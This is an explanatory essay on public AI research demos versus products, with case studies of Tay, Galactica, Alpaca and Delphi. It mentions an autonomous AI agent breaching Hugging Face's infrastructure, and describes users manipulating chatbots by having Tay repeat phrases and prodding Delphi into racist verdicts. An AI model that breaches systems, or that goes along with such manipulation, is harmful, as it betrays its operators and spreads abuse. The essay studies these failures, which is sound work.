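# Public demos of AI research prototypes: how their risks and duties differ from those of products

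## What is a public research demo?

A public research demo is an interface that lets anyone, or nearly anyone, use a system built to show or study a research result. In artificial intelligence, it is usually a web page where visitors can type text or upload a picture. The page runs their input through a model, a trained program that produces an answer. For example, a university group that has published a paper on machine translation might put up a page where readers can try their own sentences. People usually contrast such demos with product deployment, which means offering a system as a maintained service for people to rely on, whether or not they pay for it.

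The consequences of an error vary widely between demos. AI2's *Featured Demos*, a page from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, labels both Iconary and SUPP.AI "Prototype". Iconary is a drawing-and-guessing game that people play with an AI partner. SUPP.AI is a search tool covering 1,923 supplements, 2,727 drugs and 55,946 interactions, with evidence that software extracts from the scientific literature. A bad guess in Iconary harms nobody, but an interaction missing from SUPP.AI could matter a good deal to someone taking the two substances involved.

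A demo lets readers of a paper choose their own examples instead of seeing only those the developers selected. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that developers who keep an image generator closed can cherry-pick what they publish, such as only images of animals or human silhouettes.

A demo also differs from a release of downloadable weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. In a demo, the model stays on a server the developer owns or rents, and visitors send inputs and get outputs back. The developer can end all access by taking the page down, which isn't possible once other people have copies of the weights.

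A paid beta is an unfinished version of something a company intends to sell, and its customers have at least a contract and somewhere to send complaints. Companies also call some early public releases "research previews", which blurs the boundary between betas and research demos. In a covert field experiment, researchers deploy a system among people who do not know they are dealing with one. A demo's visitors are organic users, meaning they come by choice. They normally know that a machine is answering, but they may not know that someone is keeping what they type.

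Whether a system is a public research demo depends on its purpose, which can be hard to tell from outside. *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real* (Hawking, 2026) describes a public website that called itself the "Research Chamber" and put three language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, through scenarios of simulated pain. Someone using the name "terrafying" had apparently set it up. To Hawking, it felt less like an experiment than a machine for producing lurid fiction. If he is right, the site is not a research demo despite its name, because it has no research result to show, though a visitor would struggle to tell that from the page.

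### One request, from browser to log

Putting a model online used to take substantial engineering. It is now easier, largely because of Gradio, a free software package that lets a researcher wrap a model in a web page with a few lines of code. Before introducing the package in *Gradio*, Abid, Abdalla and colleagues (2019) interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers who worked with specialists from other fields. Many wanted to open their models to the general public as well as to colleagues. In the pilot study, one researcher set Gradio up on a lab server in about ten minutes and sent the link to a cardiologist. The cardiologist uploaded his own ultrasound images and painted over a pacemaker to see whether the model would stop reporting one, which it did. Flipping the image, however, often disrupted the model's predictions. Gradio worked very well for a colleague like him, and members of the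 public can use the same link.

Suppose a small university group has trained a chatbot for research on conversation and put it online with Gradio. A visitor asks it how many alcoholic drinks are safe with a painkiller.

A visitor's question travels from the browser to whichever machine runs the demo. With a Gradio share link, that machine is the research group's own server, and the question and answer pass through an encrypted tunnel. *Sharing demos with others*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, says that the link works for up to 72 hours and that anyone who has it can use the demo. It therefore advises developers to make sure that their code exposes no sensitive information and allows no critical changes to their device. For a longer-lasting demo, the group can make a Space, a web app that runs on Hugging Face's computers. The company's *Spaces Overview* offers demos "in minutes",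 and its *Hub documentation* puts the number of Spaces at over 2 million. Because a Space can hold any web app, that figure is only an upper limit on the number of research demos there.

A company with a product usually has security staff watching this part of the system. In a small group, that job often falls to whoever wrote the code. The software makes up for some of this lack of staff. According to Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5*, the Gradio team had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the package and fixed what the firm found before release, so a developer with no training in web security gets sensible defaults. But the software still needs updates. *CVE-2026-27167 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Gradio from version 4.16.0 until the repair in 6.6.0. In apps that had a login button and ran outside Spaces, such as on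 a lab server, the server fetched its own Hugging Face access token when a visitor opened the login address. Somebody has to install the newer version, and the student who built the demo may have graduated.

The visitor's prompt next goes through an input filter, if the demo has one. Content filters are programs that check what goes into or comes out of a model and block what they class as harmful. The sample code in Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU*, a guide to the company's shared processors, sends the prompt straight to an image generator and returns the pictures, and it contains no filter of its own. A team that wants a filter has to write one, use an existing one or choose a model that comes with one.

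The research group also has to decide what its chatbot should block, which is as much a value judgement as an engineering problem. Solaiman notes that the filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, mainly stopped sexual images and let violence and gore through, and that blocking sensitive topics can end up blocking whole identity groups. Companies with products employ moderators and policy staff to debate what to block and review what gets through, while the research group has only its own lab meetings for this work.

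The model then computes an answer, which costs money. Hugging Face charges $0.40 an hour for its cheapest graphics processor and $2.50 for the much larger A100, or about $290 and $1,800 for a month of continuous use. A free account in good standing can host two Spaces on shared processors at no charge, but each visitor gets only 2 minutes of processor time a day, or 5 if they have a free account. This quota also helps against abuse because it acts as a rate limit, a cap on how much one person can generate. A Space on free hardware stops running after a period without visitors. Unlike a product, a demo that suddenly becomes popular tends to have no budget that can grow with its audience and no engineers on call when it fails at night.

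A demo can also use a second filter to check the model's answer before the visitor sees it. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), a study of chatbots that learn to converse directly from examples, reviews the methods that researchers had tried by then. The most successful in one comparison was a classifier that checked both sides of the conversation and substituted a stock reply whenever the user or the model wrote something offensive. The same research team trained a classifier to catch requests for medical advice, and a demo with that filter would answer the painkiller question with a stock reply instead of whatever the model wrote. Dinan and colleagues add that procedures for reducing harm may not exist yet or may be impractical for small labs. Ready-made filters have become much easier to get since 2021, so the technical obstacles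 are smaller, but someone still has to tune the filter and read the complaints.

Last, the demo may keep a record. Gradio puts a "Flag" button under the output. According to Gradio's *Flagging* reference page, a click by default saves the input and output to a spreadsheet file on the machine that runs the demo. The developer can change one setting to "auto", which removes the button and saves everything visitors submit. Gradio's *Using Flagging* asks developers to make sure that users understand when the demo saves their data and what happens to it, but the setting works even if nobody tells them.

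A sizable product company has someone whose job is to decide how long to keep such records and who may open them, whereas in a lab they can sit in a folder for years. Renting space from a specialist host such as Hugging Face transfers some of the security work but does not remove the risk. Underhill (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* that an autonomous AI agent had breached the company's production infrastructure.

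### What a demo reveals, and to whom

When Solaiman drew up her scale of release options in 2023, much of the debate was about whether AI systems should be open or closed. She replaced the pair with six options, based on generative systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022:

1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access
4. access through the cloud or an API, a channel by which other programs can query the model
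5. downloadable
6. fully open, training data and code included

As a release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study more of the system, but the developer has less control over it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. Stability AI planned a similar gradual release for Stable Diffusion, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

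A demo gives visitors hosted access to a model. Solaiman describes this as "simple input-output probing" because visitors can submit inputs and see the outputs, but they cannot retrain the model or examine the data behind it. This reveals much less than the weights would, but attackers can sometimes extract private training data from a language model by querying it. On a public Hugging Face Space, visitors can also read and copy the demo's source code. If the weights are public as well, anyone with some skill can duplicate the demo and remove any filter it has.

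The scale ranks systems by what developers release and doesn't account for who uses them. Solaiman notes that an easily usable interface can push a system towards the open end of the scale, with less control of risk, even though it formally belongs in the middle.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which determines whether a component is available, from access, which is whether people can use it in practice. Access has three parts: resourcing (the hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill they require) and utility (whether the system handles the user's language or takes images, for example). Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but by the paper's figures, running them locally took at least eight H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the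 cost of the servers. Using the same model through someone else's web page requires only a browser.

A demo reveals less than released weights do and usually reaches more people, but the difference in reach is not always clear. Small models run on a laptop, and other people build interfaces for released weights, some of which may become more popular than anything the original lab would host. Still, a team that adds a demo to its paper brings in people who would never have downloaded anything.

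Dinan and colleagues, whose framework helps researchers decide whether and how to release a chatbot, compare two hypothetical releases of the same model, one as weights and one as a small chat demo. The weights go mostly to people who know machine learning, while the demo draws a general audience with different expectations and less understanding of the system's limits. But the demo's hosts can limit the number of users and block abusive ones, which people who publish weights cannot do.

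An interface also hides details of the system. Solaiman and colleagues observe that users may not see the filters layered over a model, and that the host can swap the model without notice. This is a nuisance in a product, but it partly defeats the purpose of a research demo, since visitors who believe they are testing the published model may be testing its filter.

### How harm can occur

Dinan and colleagues nickname three types of harm that arise from what a chatbot writes. One is the "instigator" or "Tay" effect, in which the system itself produces harmful content, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it was launched and shut down in March 2016. The degree of harm depends partly on the listener. In their milder example, an early version of the chatbot ALANA read out a news article and told its listener that Santa Claus was definitely dead.

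The "yea-sayer" or "ELIZA" effect occurs when a system goes along with a user's harmful statement. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that turned users' own words back on them. A reply such as "I agree with you!" becomes offensive when it answers a hateful remark, so a filter that checks only the reply will let it through. This problem will come up often in open demos, since Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5 and 30 percent of what users write to chatbots is abusive.

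The "impostor" effect occurs when a system gives unsafe advice in a situation where safety is at stake. In a 2018 study of voice assistants, a participant told Siri, Apple's assistant, that they were taking OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that they could drink until then. The researchers recorded the potential harm as death. Siri was a finished product from one of the richest companies in the world, which is a reason not to assume that such failures are limited to prototypes.

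Other harms come from adversarial use, which is meant to make a system produce false, offensive or dangerous output. Early users of ChatGPT and Google's Bard got malicious code out of them, and Solaiman and colleagues argue that a good interface helps unskilled attackers for the same reason it helps unskilled physicians. Adversarial use is more complicated in a research demo, because the team may well want people to try to break it. The cardiologist with the paint tool did this with excellent motives, but a hostile stranger's attempts can look much the same in a log.

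Storing conversations also creates a privacy risk. The visitor who asked about the painkiller has told the lab about a prescription and a plan to drink, and a break-in or a carelessly shared file could expose both. If the team later trains a model on the conversations, the model could also repeat them. Dinan and colleagues mention Lee-Luda, a commercial chatbot that critics said exposed its users' personal information.

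Finally, a demo can harm people who never used it. Apps that put a simple interface on an image generator have let people make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and Solaiman and colleagues note that minors have been among both the makers and the victims. A disclaimer does nothing for the people pictured, because they never saw it or agreed to the demo's terms.

### Demo and product compared

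| | Public research demo | Product deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To show or study a research result | To provide a service for people to rely on |
| Audience | Peers, journalists and the curious; hard to predict | Customers or registered users |
| Prior testing | Mostly of the research claim; safety testing varies | Usually includes safety, security and load tests |
| Support | The researchers, when they have time | Moderators, security staff, engineers on call |
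| Duration | From a few days to as long as someone maintains it | Indefinite, with updates |
| Money | A grant, free hosting or a lab's own hardware | Revenue or investment |

These are typical cases, and nearly every row has exceptions. Some products are free, short-lived and badly tested, and some demos come from very large companies with every kind of staff listed in the right-hand column.

Purpose is the most plausible difference in kind between a research demo and a product. When a demo fails in an interesting way, the team learns something it set out to learn, whereas a failure in a product is just a defect. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, gives "Research Release" its own category in its guidance on deploying models, which suggests that at least some people in the field see a real boundary between the two.

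The other differences in the table, however, are all matters of degree. A demo's audience, testing, staff and money can each change gradually, without anyone deciding that it has become a product. The visitor with the painkiller reads the same sentence whether the system is a demo or a product, and may act on it. It is an open question whether purpose alone is enough to justify different duties, since the visitor cannot see it and the team can misdescribe it.

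## Why were some research demos withdrawn within days?

Three well-known demos closed within about a week of opening: Microsoft's Tay in March 2016, Meta's Galactica in November 2022 and Stanford University's Alpaca in March 2023. Each had a content filter, and its builders presented it at least partly as research. They closed for different reasons. After Galactica and Alpaca went offline, outsiders could still get the model or the means to rebuild it.

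### Tay

Tay was a chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter. Anyone could tweet at it, and its replies were public. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched it on 23 March 2016, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a borderline research demo, since the company had a research question but also hoped to amuse an audience. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the company's head of research, described Tay as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already ran a chatbot called XiaoIce, which some 40 million people in China were using, and it wanted to know whether something similar would appeal in a very different culture. *Sad day for AIs everywhere* (Braverman, 2016) quotes a press report that says Tay was also meant to "experiment with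 and conduct research on conversational understanding".

Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot. Users got round these precautions with very simple methods. Tay would repeat phrases people fed it, as the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity points out in *TayAndYou*, so strangers could have a Microsoft account publish a sentence they had written. O'Reilly, citing the Guardian, reported that users encouraged it to repeat variations on a slogan praising Hitler and on the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Tay also responded to pictures of faces with a small stock of remarks, so users could choose a picture that made a remark offensive.

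It is less clear how much Tay learned from this. Smerity disputes the usual account that internet users taught the bot to be racist. He argues that Tay was "toxic before human contact", because many of the replies that drew most attention were nearly exact copies of older tweets. He thinks it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after launch. Microsoft had given no details of the model, so this is only a plausible reading of the tweets. If he is right, much of the blame belongs to whoever chose the training data rather than to the users.

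Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours, at first for "adjustments", according to BBC's *Tay*. In an apology that Friday, Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but he also took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility. He wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. The company deleted some of the worst tweets, though many were still up when the report that Braverman quoted appeared. Microsoft had not released the model itself, so outsiders had only tweets and screenshots. Press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* say that Tay returned briefly and tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. They also describe a more restricted successor, Zo, which was at first available only by invitation.

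Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Microsoft should have expected its software to misbehave. Testers can examine ordinary software in the form that the public will use, because it stays fixed after release, but software that learns from its users keeps changing, and nobody can test in advance what it will become. Its developers may not know which bad behaviour to expect, but they know that some unforeseen behaviour is likely. Miller and colleagues conclude that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse for releasing it. They had published a version of this argument in 2008, and in 2011 they wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

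They also argue that Microsoft staff should have watched Tay closely during its first 24 hours, which they call a minimum level of professional behaviour. If staff had caught the offensive tweets before publication, the attackers would never have known whether they had succeeded, and they would have lost the large public audience that made the attack worthwhile.

Reading every tweet the bot posted is a demanding standard, but Microsoft could have met it. Merity counts over 96,000 tweets in a day, more than one a second. At ten seconds each, reading them all would have taken about 267 hours, or about 33 people working an eight-hour shift. A university lab could not have managed that, but it could have made the bot tweet less often.

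If Merity is right that Tay was not learning, the argument from learning is weaker. But the failure then looks even easier to foresee, because predicting what strangers will do with a bot that repeats whatever they type requires no theory of learning software.

Lee's defence was that developers cannot predict every misuse without making mistakes, and that they have to improve AI systems with many people and "often in public forums". Miller and colleagues answer with the example of Candid, a social media app whose software learned to judge whether users' posts were constructive but published no writing of its own. Microsoft could have studied conversation that way at much less risk. But there is no real substitute for letting some young Americans talk to Tay to find out whether they would enjoy it. The main question is whether that trial had to be open to all of Twitter.

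### Galactica

Meta's AI researchers and Papers with Code, a website for research papers and their code, put Galactica, a language model for science, online on 15 November 2022. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe training it on 106 billion tokens, or pieces of text, most of them from 48 million papers. They hoped that such models would replace search engines as the way people access scientific knowledge. Visitors to the demo could ask for a literature review, an encyclopedia article, lecture notes or the answer to a question.

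Meta's launch site called Galactica "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe" (Ars Technica, *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled*, 2022). Meta also advertised that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write scientific code. On launch day, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that anyone who typed in some text would get a paper with relevant references and formulas.

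The researchers' own results were much more modest. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the largest Galactica model scored 20.4%. This was far better than the 8.8% scored by PaLM, a much bigger model from Google, but Galactica still got about four in five problems wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test with 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects, it chose the true answer 26% of the time, against 21% and 19% for two rival models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that this was still low. These are respectable research results, because researchers usually judge a method by whether it beats earlier ones, but a visitor who wants a maths problem solved needs to know how often the answer is right.

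The paper's limitations section lists missing closed-access articles, a bias towards citing popular papers and the model's lack of information about the three-dimensional shape of molecules. It omits hallucination, the model's tendency to generate false information, which the paper mentions only in its review of earlier work. Taylor and colleagues wrote in the section on future work that a way to verify what language models generate was "critical for production applications". They therefore knew that the output needed checking, but Meta invited the public to use the model before anyone had built a way to do this.

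AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reports that fine print on every result warned users that outputs might be unreliable and that language models were prone to hallucinate. Omar Sanseviero (2022), who worked at Hugging Face, praised Meta for offering a demo at all but found the disclaimers too weak. He wrote that the output looked too much like a real paper, and that the demo had no mechanism for identifying it as generated and no button for reporting errors. According to Vice, computer scientist Willie Agnew found that the demo's filter returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Blocking queries about AIDS is a serious defect in a tool meant to organise scientific knowledge. Meanwhile, the demo gave someone an encyclopedia entry about a fictional paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass".

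Many of the most damaging reports about Galactica came from specialists asking about their own fields, though some visitors were plainly trying to make it look foolish. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about computer models of the human body. It gave him a made-up paper and code repository credited to a real researcher at Meta, then the abstract of another nonexistent paper credited to a real researcher at Google. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote. Academics writing in The Conversation found that Galactica used the right buzzwords from their fields but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They argued that an explanation only an expert can check is of no use to the people who need one. Silicon Republic reported that Enric Domingo, an engineer, first thought Galactica was an interesting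 way to explore new topics but changed his mind after testing it further.

Meta took the demo down on Thursday 17 November. It thanked the community for its feedback and said it had "paused" the demo, while the models remained available to researchers. LeCun complained: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* that Meta, not its critics, had decided to take the demo down, and that people who don't want their work criticized shouldn't make it public. LeCun's complaint about misuse applies to the crushed glass example, but not to Black's use of the demo, which was close to what Meta had suggested.

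A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave VentureBeat a different explanation. Galactica was "absolutely a research project", she said, but people had "a product expectation" and thought they could use it to write their papers. Meta closed the demo so that it would not mislead them. She admitted that Meta had misjudged expectations and had published no guide to responsible use. She also called it a "low-key release", which is hard to reconcile with the launch site or LeCun's tweet. People expected a product partly because Meta had described Galactica as one.

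Hallucination alone does not explain Galactica's closure. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and also made things up, yet within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. One difference, according to VentureBeat, is that OpenAI's launch announcement was very clear about this weakness. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), a letter in the newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng suggested that a smaller or more trusted company would have had more leeway than Meta. His example was Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and faced little criticism.

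Ng did not think this was unfair. He argued that Meta's record on disinformation was a reason for distrust, and that a large company has more resources to get people to adopt what it releases. These are good reasons to expect more of Meta, but weaker reasons to expect less of others, since a small firm's model can also spread widely. Ng wrote that Stable Diffusion had so far done little harm, but it was then only a few months old, and people may have accepted it easily because they were paying little attention.

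### Alpaca

Meta was more careful with its next language model, Llama, released in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get it, and LeCun said this was because of the abuse Meta had received over Galactica. About a week after the release, someone leaked the weights anyway.

Five PhD students and three faculty members at Stanford built Alpaca from a small version of Llama (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They wanted academics to have a cheap model that followed instructions about as well as the commercial ones, so that they could study its faults. The team started with 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 use these as patterns to produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Training the Llama model on the results took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. When the five students compared answers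 without knowing which model had written them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

The Alpaca demo opened on 13 March. Taori and colleagues hoped that public use would expose failures they had missed, and asked visitors to flag any they found. They filtered content with OpenAI's moderation service and watermarked all the output. The watermark is a faint statistical pattern in word choice that lets others detect, with some probability, that a text came from Alpaca. The terms allowed only non-commercial use, in line with Llama's licence.

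Stanford was far more candid than Meta had been. Its announcement included examples of Alpaca naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974, and writing fluent misinformation. Taori and colleagues also wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that the model was not ready for general use. Yet they put the demo on a web page open to everybody. They restricted its use to academic research but had no evident way of checking who was an academic.

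The team closed the Alpaca demo on 21 March, eight days after opening it. In their notice, they said they had mostly achieved their goal of sharing the research in an accessible way, and they gave two reasons for stopping: "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". AI Business' *That Was Fast* and Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to 'Hallucinations' and Rising Costs* both put hallucination in their headlines, but the notice does not mention it, and the team had announced that problem on the first day. Gizmodo also noted that there was no word on exactly what had gone wrong. There is therefore much less public evidence about what visitors did with Alpaca than with Tay or Galactica.

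Hosting costs are another reason to withdraw a demo. A team pays for training once, but for hosting every hour the demo is online. At Hugging Face's current rate, running a single A100 for ten days costs $600, as much as all of Alpaca's training, and a demo in the news may need several A100s.

The data and code stayed online. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported more than 2,400 copies, or "forks", of the code by early April. The project's code page, Stanford Alpaca, also came to offer a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and Llama's. Anyone with Llama's weights could use it to recover Alpaca itself. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, but it couldn't stop people who were willing to ignore it.

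### Different causes

Microsoft withdrew Tay because strangers could control what it posted. Meta withdrew Galactica after promising far more than its researchers had measured. Stanford withdrew Alpaca because a team of eight could not keep paying for and moderating a public service. These explanations overlap a little, since Galactica also attracted mischievous users and Tay's training data may have been bad from the start.

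Some of these demos' problems would have been much easier to address than others. Microsoft could have stopped Tay from repeating what people told it to, and paid staff to watch the rest. Meta could have rewritten its launch page in an afternoon. A more modest description would have told visitors what they were looking at, though it would not have made Galactica accurate, which nobody knew how to do at the time. As Ng explained, language models learn to produce likely text, and a made-up fact can be very likely text. Stanford had no such quick fix, because a better filter needs people to build and maintain it. The obvious alternative was to let in fewer visitors.

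Small staffs and budgets, often cited as the main practical difference between research demos and products, explain Alpaca's withdrawal but not those of Tay and Galactica, which were built by some of the richest companies in the world. Microsoft had plenty of people who could have watched Tay, and Lee's account doesn't make clear how closely anyone did.

Public criticism does not force a builder to withdraw a demo. Delphi, a demo that gave moral judgements, and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 stayed online despite complaints similar to those about the withdrawn demos.

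All three withdrawn demos were open to everyone from the first day. Microsoft and Meta both limited access the next time, requiring an invitation for Zo and an application for Llama. Ng had recommended limited-access trials before any wide release of a model like Galactica. Such a trial would probably have revealed Galactica's invented references, since specialists found them within hours. It might have helped less with Tay, because Tay's testers had presumably not been trying to embarrass Microsoft.

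### What did closing the demo achieve?

Public access to Tay ended when Microsoft shut it down, because Microsoft had the only working copy. But Meta had published Galactica in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, and these models stayed available after the demo closed. Gelman wrote that he didn't quite understand what it meant to pause a demo when the models were still available.

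Whether closing the Galactica demo helped depends on which danger Meta wanted to prevent. Pineau worried about visitors who would take a made-up reference for a real one. Most of them would never have installed a language model, so closing the web page protected them fairly well. Black also worried that realistic but false text would slip into scientific papers and that other scientists would cite it. People who set out to forge papers in quantity have a reason to download a model and learn to run it. The largest Galactica model needed about 240 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, which requires several data-centre processors, but the smallest could run on a laptop, so the closure only inconvenienced a determined forger.

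Withdrawing the Galactica demo also had drawbacks. It shut out users, including the curious and sceptical ones who had found most of the model's known faults in under three days. Sanseviero had counted the demo among the things that went well, because it let a much wider audience look for failures and biases. Gelman, though annoyed with LeCun, wrote in the comments on his own post that he would prefer Meta to put the demo back. The hosted version was also the one with a warning and a filter, though poor ones, and an owner who could improve them.

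A closed demo can quickly reappear under another name. Within about two weeks of the Alpaca demo's closure, the Stanford Daily found a live demo on Hugging Face of Alpaca-LoRA, a spin-off by Stanford graduate Eric Wang. According to its code page, Alpaca-LoRA could also run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. Stanford had no control over what filters or watermarks, if any, other people added to their versions. Taori and colleagues had written at launch that users could get round the safeguards once the weights were released or people trained similar models. They said they were adding the safeguards partly to encourage better habits in the field.

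Taking a demo down stops its builder from producing harmful text itself and ends the cost of running it, both of which are legitimate aims. But a team that expects to want control over a model later has to decide to keep that control before it publishes the weights or the training recipe.

### Injury, offence and embarrassment

Critics called Galactica dangerous, and Microsoft apologised for Tay's hurtful tweets. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists Twitter users as the party harmed by Tay. It classes the harm as intangible and notes racist and misogynist content and attacks on certain religions. Its entry on Galactica, *Incident 399*, lists Meta, Facebook and minority groups as the allegedly harmed parties. The entry also lists Meta and Facebook as the system's developers, so it partly records a company's embarrassment at its own demo.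 Neither entry describes a physical injury or a financial loss.

The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a looser standard for what it counts. Its entry *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022) includes an AI-generated summary that lists misinformation, racist remarks and reputational harm, but does not identify anyone who believed the misinformation or acted on it.

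The incident-analysis framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates harm that has occurred from harm that might. Tay publicly abused particular groups under a large company's name, which was actual harm and more than an embarrassment. Galactica attached two researchers' names to papers they never wrote, and its filter blocked subjects that matter to minorities. The flood of fake science was a prediction, and so was any injury from eating glass. LeCun argued, fairly, that people had long warned about the misuse of language models and that it largely hadn't happened. Press reports of Alpaca's closure do not identify anyone the demo harmed.

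This record is a poor guide to rare or slow harms. The demos were open for between one and eight days, and both databases rely heavily on journalists, who are more likely to notice a bot praising Hitler than a wrong answer about a medicine. Someone harmed by acting on such an answer from Alpaca might never have connected the harm with the answer, and Stanford would have been unlikely to hear about it.

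## What happened when criticised demos stayed online?

The owners of Delphi and BlenderBot 3 kept their demos running through the criticism and used what visitors typed to train better versions. They also published a good deal about what went wrong, enough in BlenderBot's case to estimate how many offensive replies people saw.

### Delphi

Delphi returned a short moral verdict on any situation a visitor described. The Allen Institute for AI, or AI2, opened the demo on 14 October 2021 and published a research paper with it, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) shows how Delphi could adjust to context. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

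The team trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The number of separate opinions was smaller than 1.7 million, because software produced many of the entries by rewording others. For example, it could turn "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and mark the new sentence as wrong. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article, describes the workers as mainly educated, white Americans.

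Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of the judgements that the team had kept out of training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI. This is a strong research result, but even a low error rate produces many errors in a popular demo. AI2 (2021) reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks, and the total later passed four million. At the same error rate, four million queries would produce nearly 290,000 verdicts that crowdworkers would have disputed. The real number may well have been higher, since many visitors were looking for questions that Delphi would get wrong.

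Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, who work on the philosophy of AI at the University of Pittsburgh, collected examples of Delphi's bad answers in the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but mashing potatoes violently to feed them as immoral. Visitors could also easily prod it into racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers. The full headline of Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) called it "super racist", and the AI Incident Database's *Allen Institute for AI* page lists it for racially biased advice.

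AI2 added warnings to the site after the criticism. According to Allen and Karlan, it posted a disclaimer within days of the launch, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. The new terms described Delphi as a way to study the promises and "more importantly, the limitations" of modelling people's moral judgements, and acknowledged that it could still produce offensive statements. The team also kept revising the model. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* mentions three reported updates and says Delphi had begun to answer "It's wrong" when asked about committing genocide to make everybody happy.

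Delphi's researchers admitted they were surprised by how hard people tried to expose its limits. Allen and Karlan reply that anyone even loosely familiar with Tay should have expected it. They also worry that ordinary visitors may never come across the flaws and may assume that a system named after an oracle has some moral authority. These visitors needed a warning more than the people mocking Delphi, who already knew it was unreliable, but the early ones arrived before AI2 had written one.

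The team kept the Delphi demo open and turned some of its bad answers into training data. Jiang and colleagues report picking 78,131 queries that visitors had typed, about 59,000 of them concerning gender, race or other social identities. At least three crowdworkers checked each of Delphi's answers and corrected the ones they thought wrong. The team trained a revised model, Delphi+, on these corrections and the original data, and put it on the site.

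To measure the improvement, the researchers combined rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly disagreed with 1.3% of them, and Delphi+ with 0.7%. But the test was much easier than the public's queries. It found no gender bias in the original Delphi, although visitors had drawn sexist answers from it. A model that endorses everyone's right to equal pay can still misjudge "black people walking towards you at night", a visitor's query that Delphi got wrong.

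The team used less than 2% of the four million queries for Delphi+. Even if it had to pick out useful ones, it could probably have collected enough in the first few weeks. Keeping the demo open longer needs another justification, such as letting outsiders check whether the repairs had worked.

### Was the task itself the problem?

Better data and clearer warnings help only if the project makes sense. Two days after the launch, the AI researcher Mike Cook tweeted that there was "no possible 'working' version of this". Within weeks, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) set out this objection in detail. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended it to any system that produces moral verdicts from text, and called such systems "unsafe at any accuracy".

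Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it predicted what people would say about a situation without claiming that they were right. Talat and colleagues accept that a collection of judgements might help researchers describe a population's views, as a survey does. But their central argument is that someone who asks about an action and reads "It's wrong" is being told what to do, whatever the builders intended. By then the site carried a notice that its outputs "should not be used for advice for humans". If Talat and colleagues are right, the notice does not solve the problem, because a moral verdict is normative in any context.

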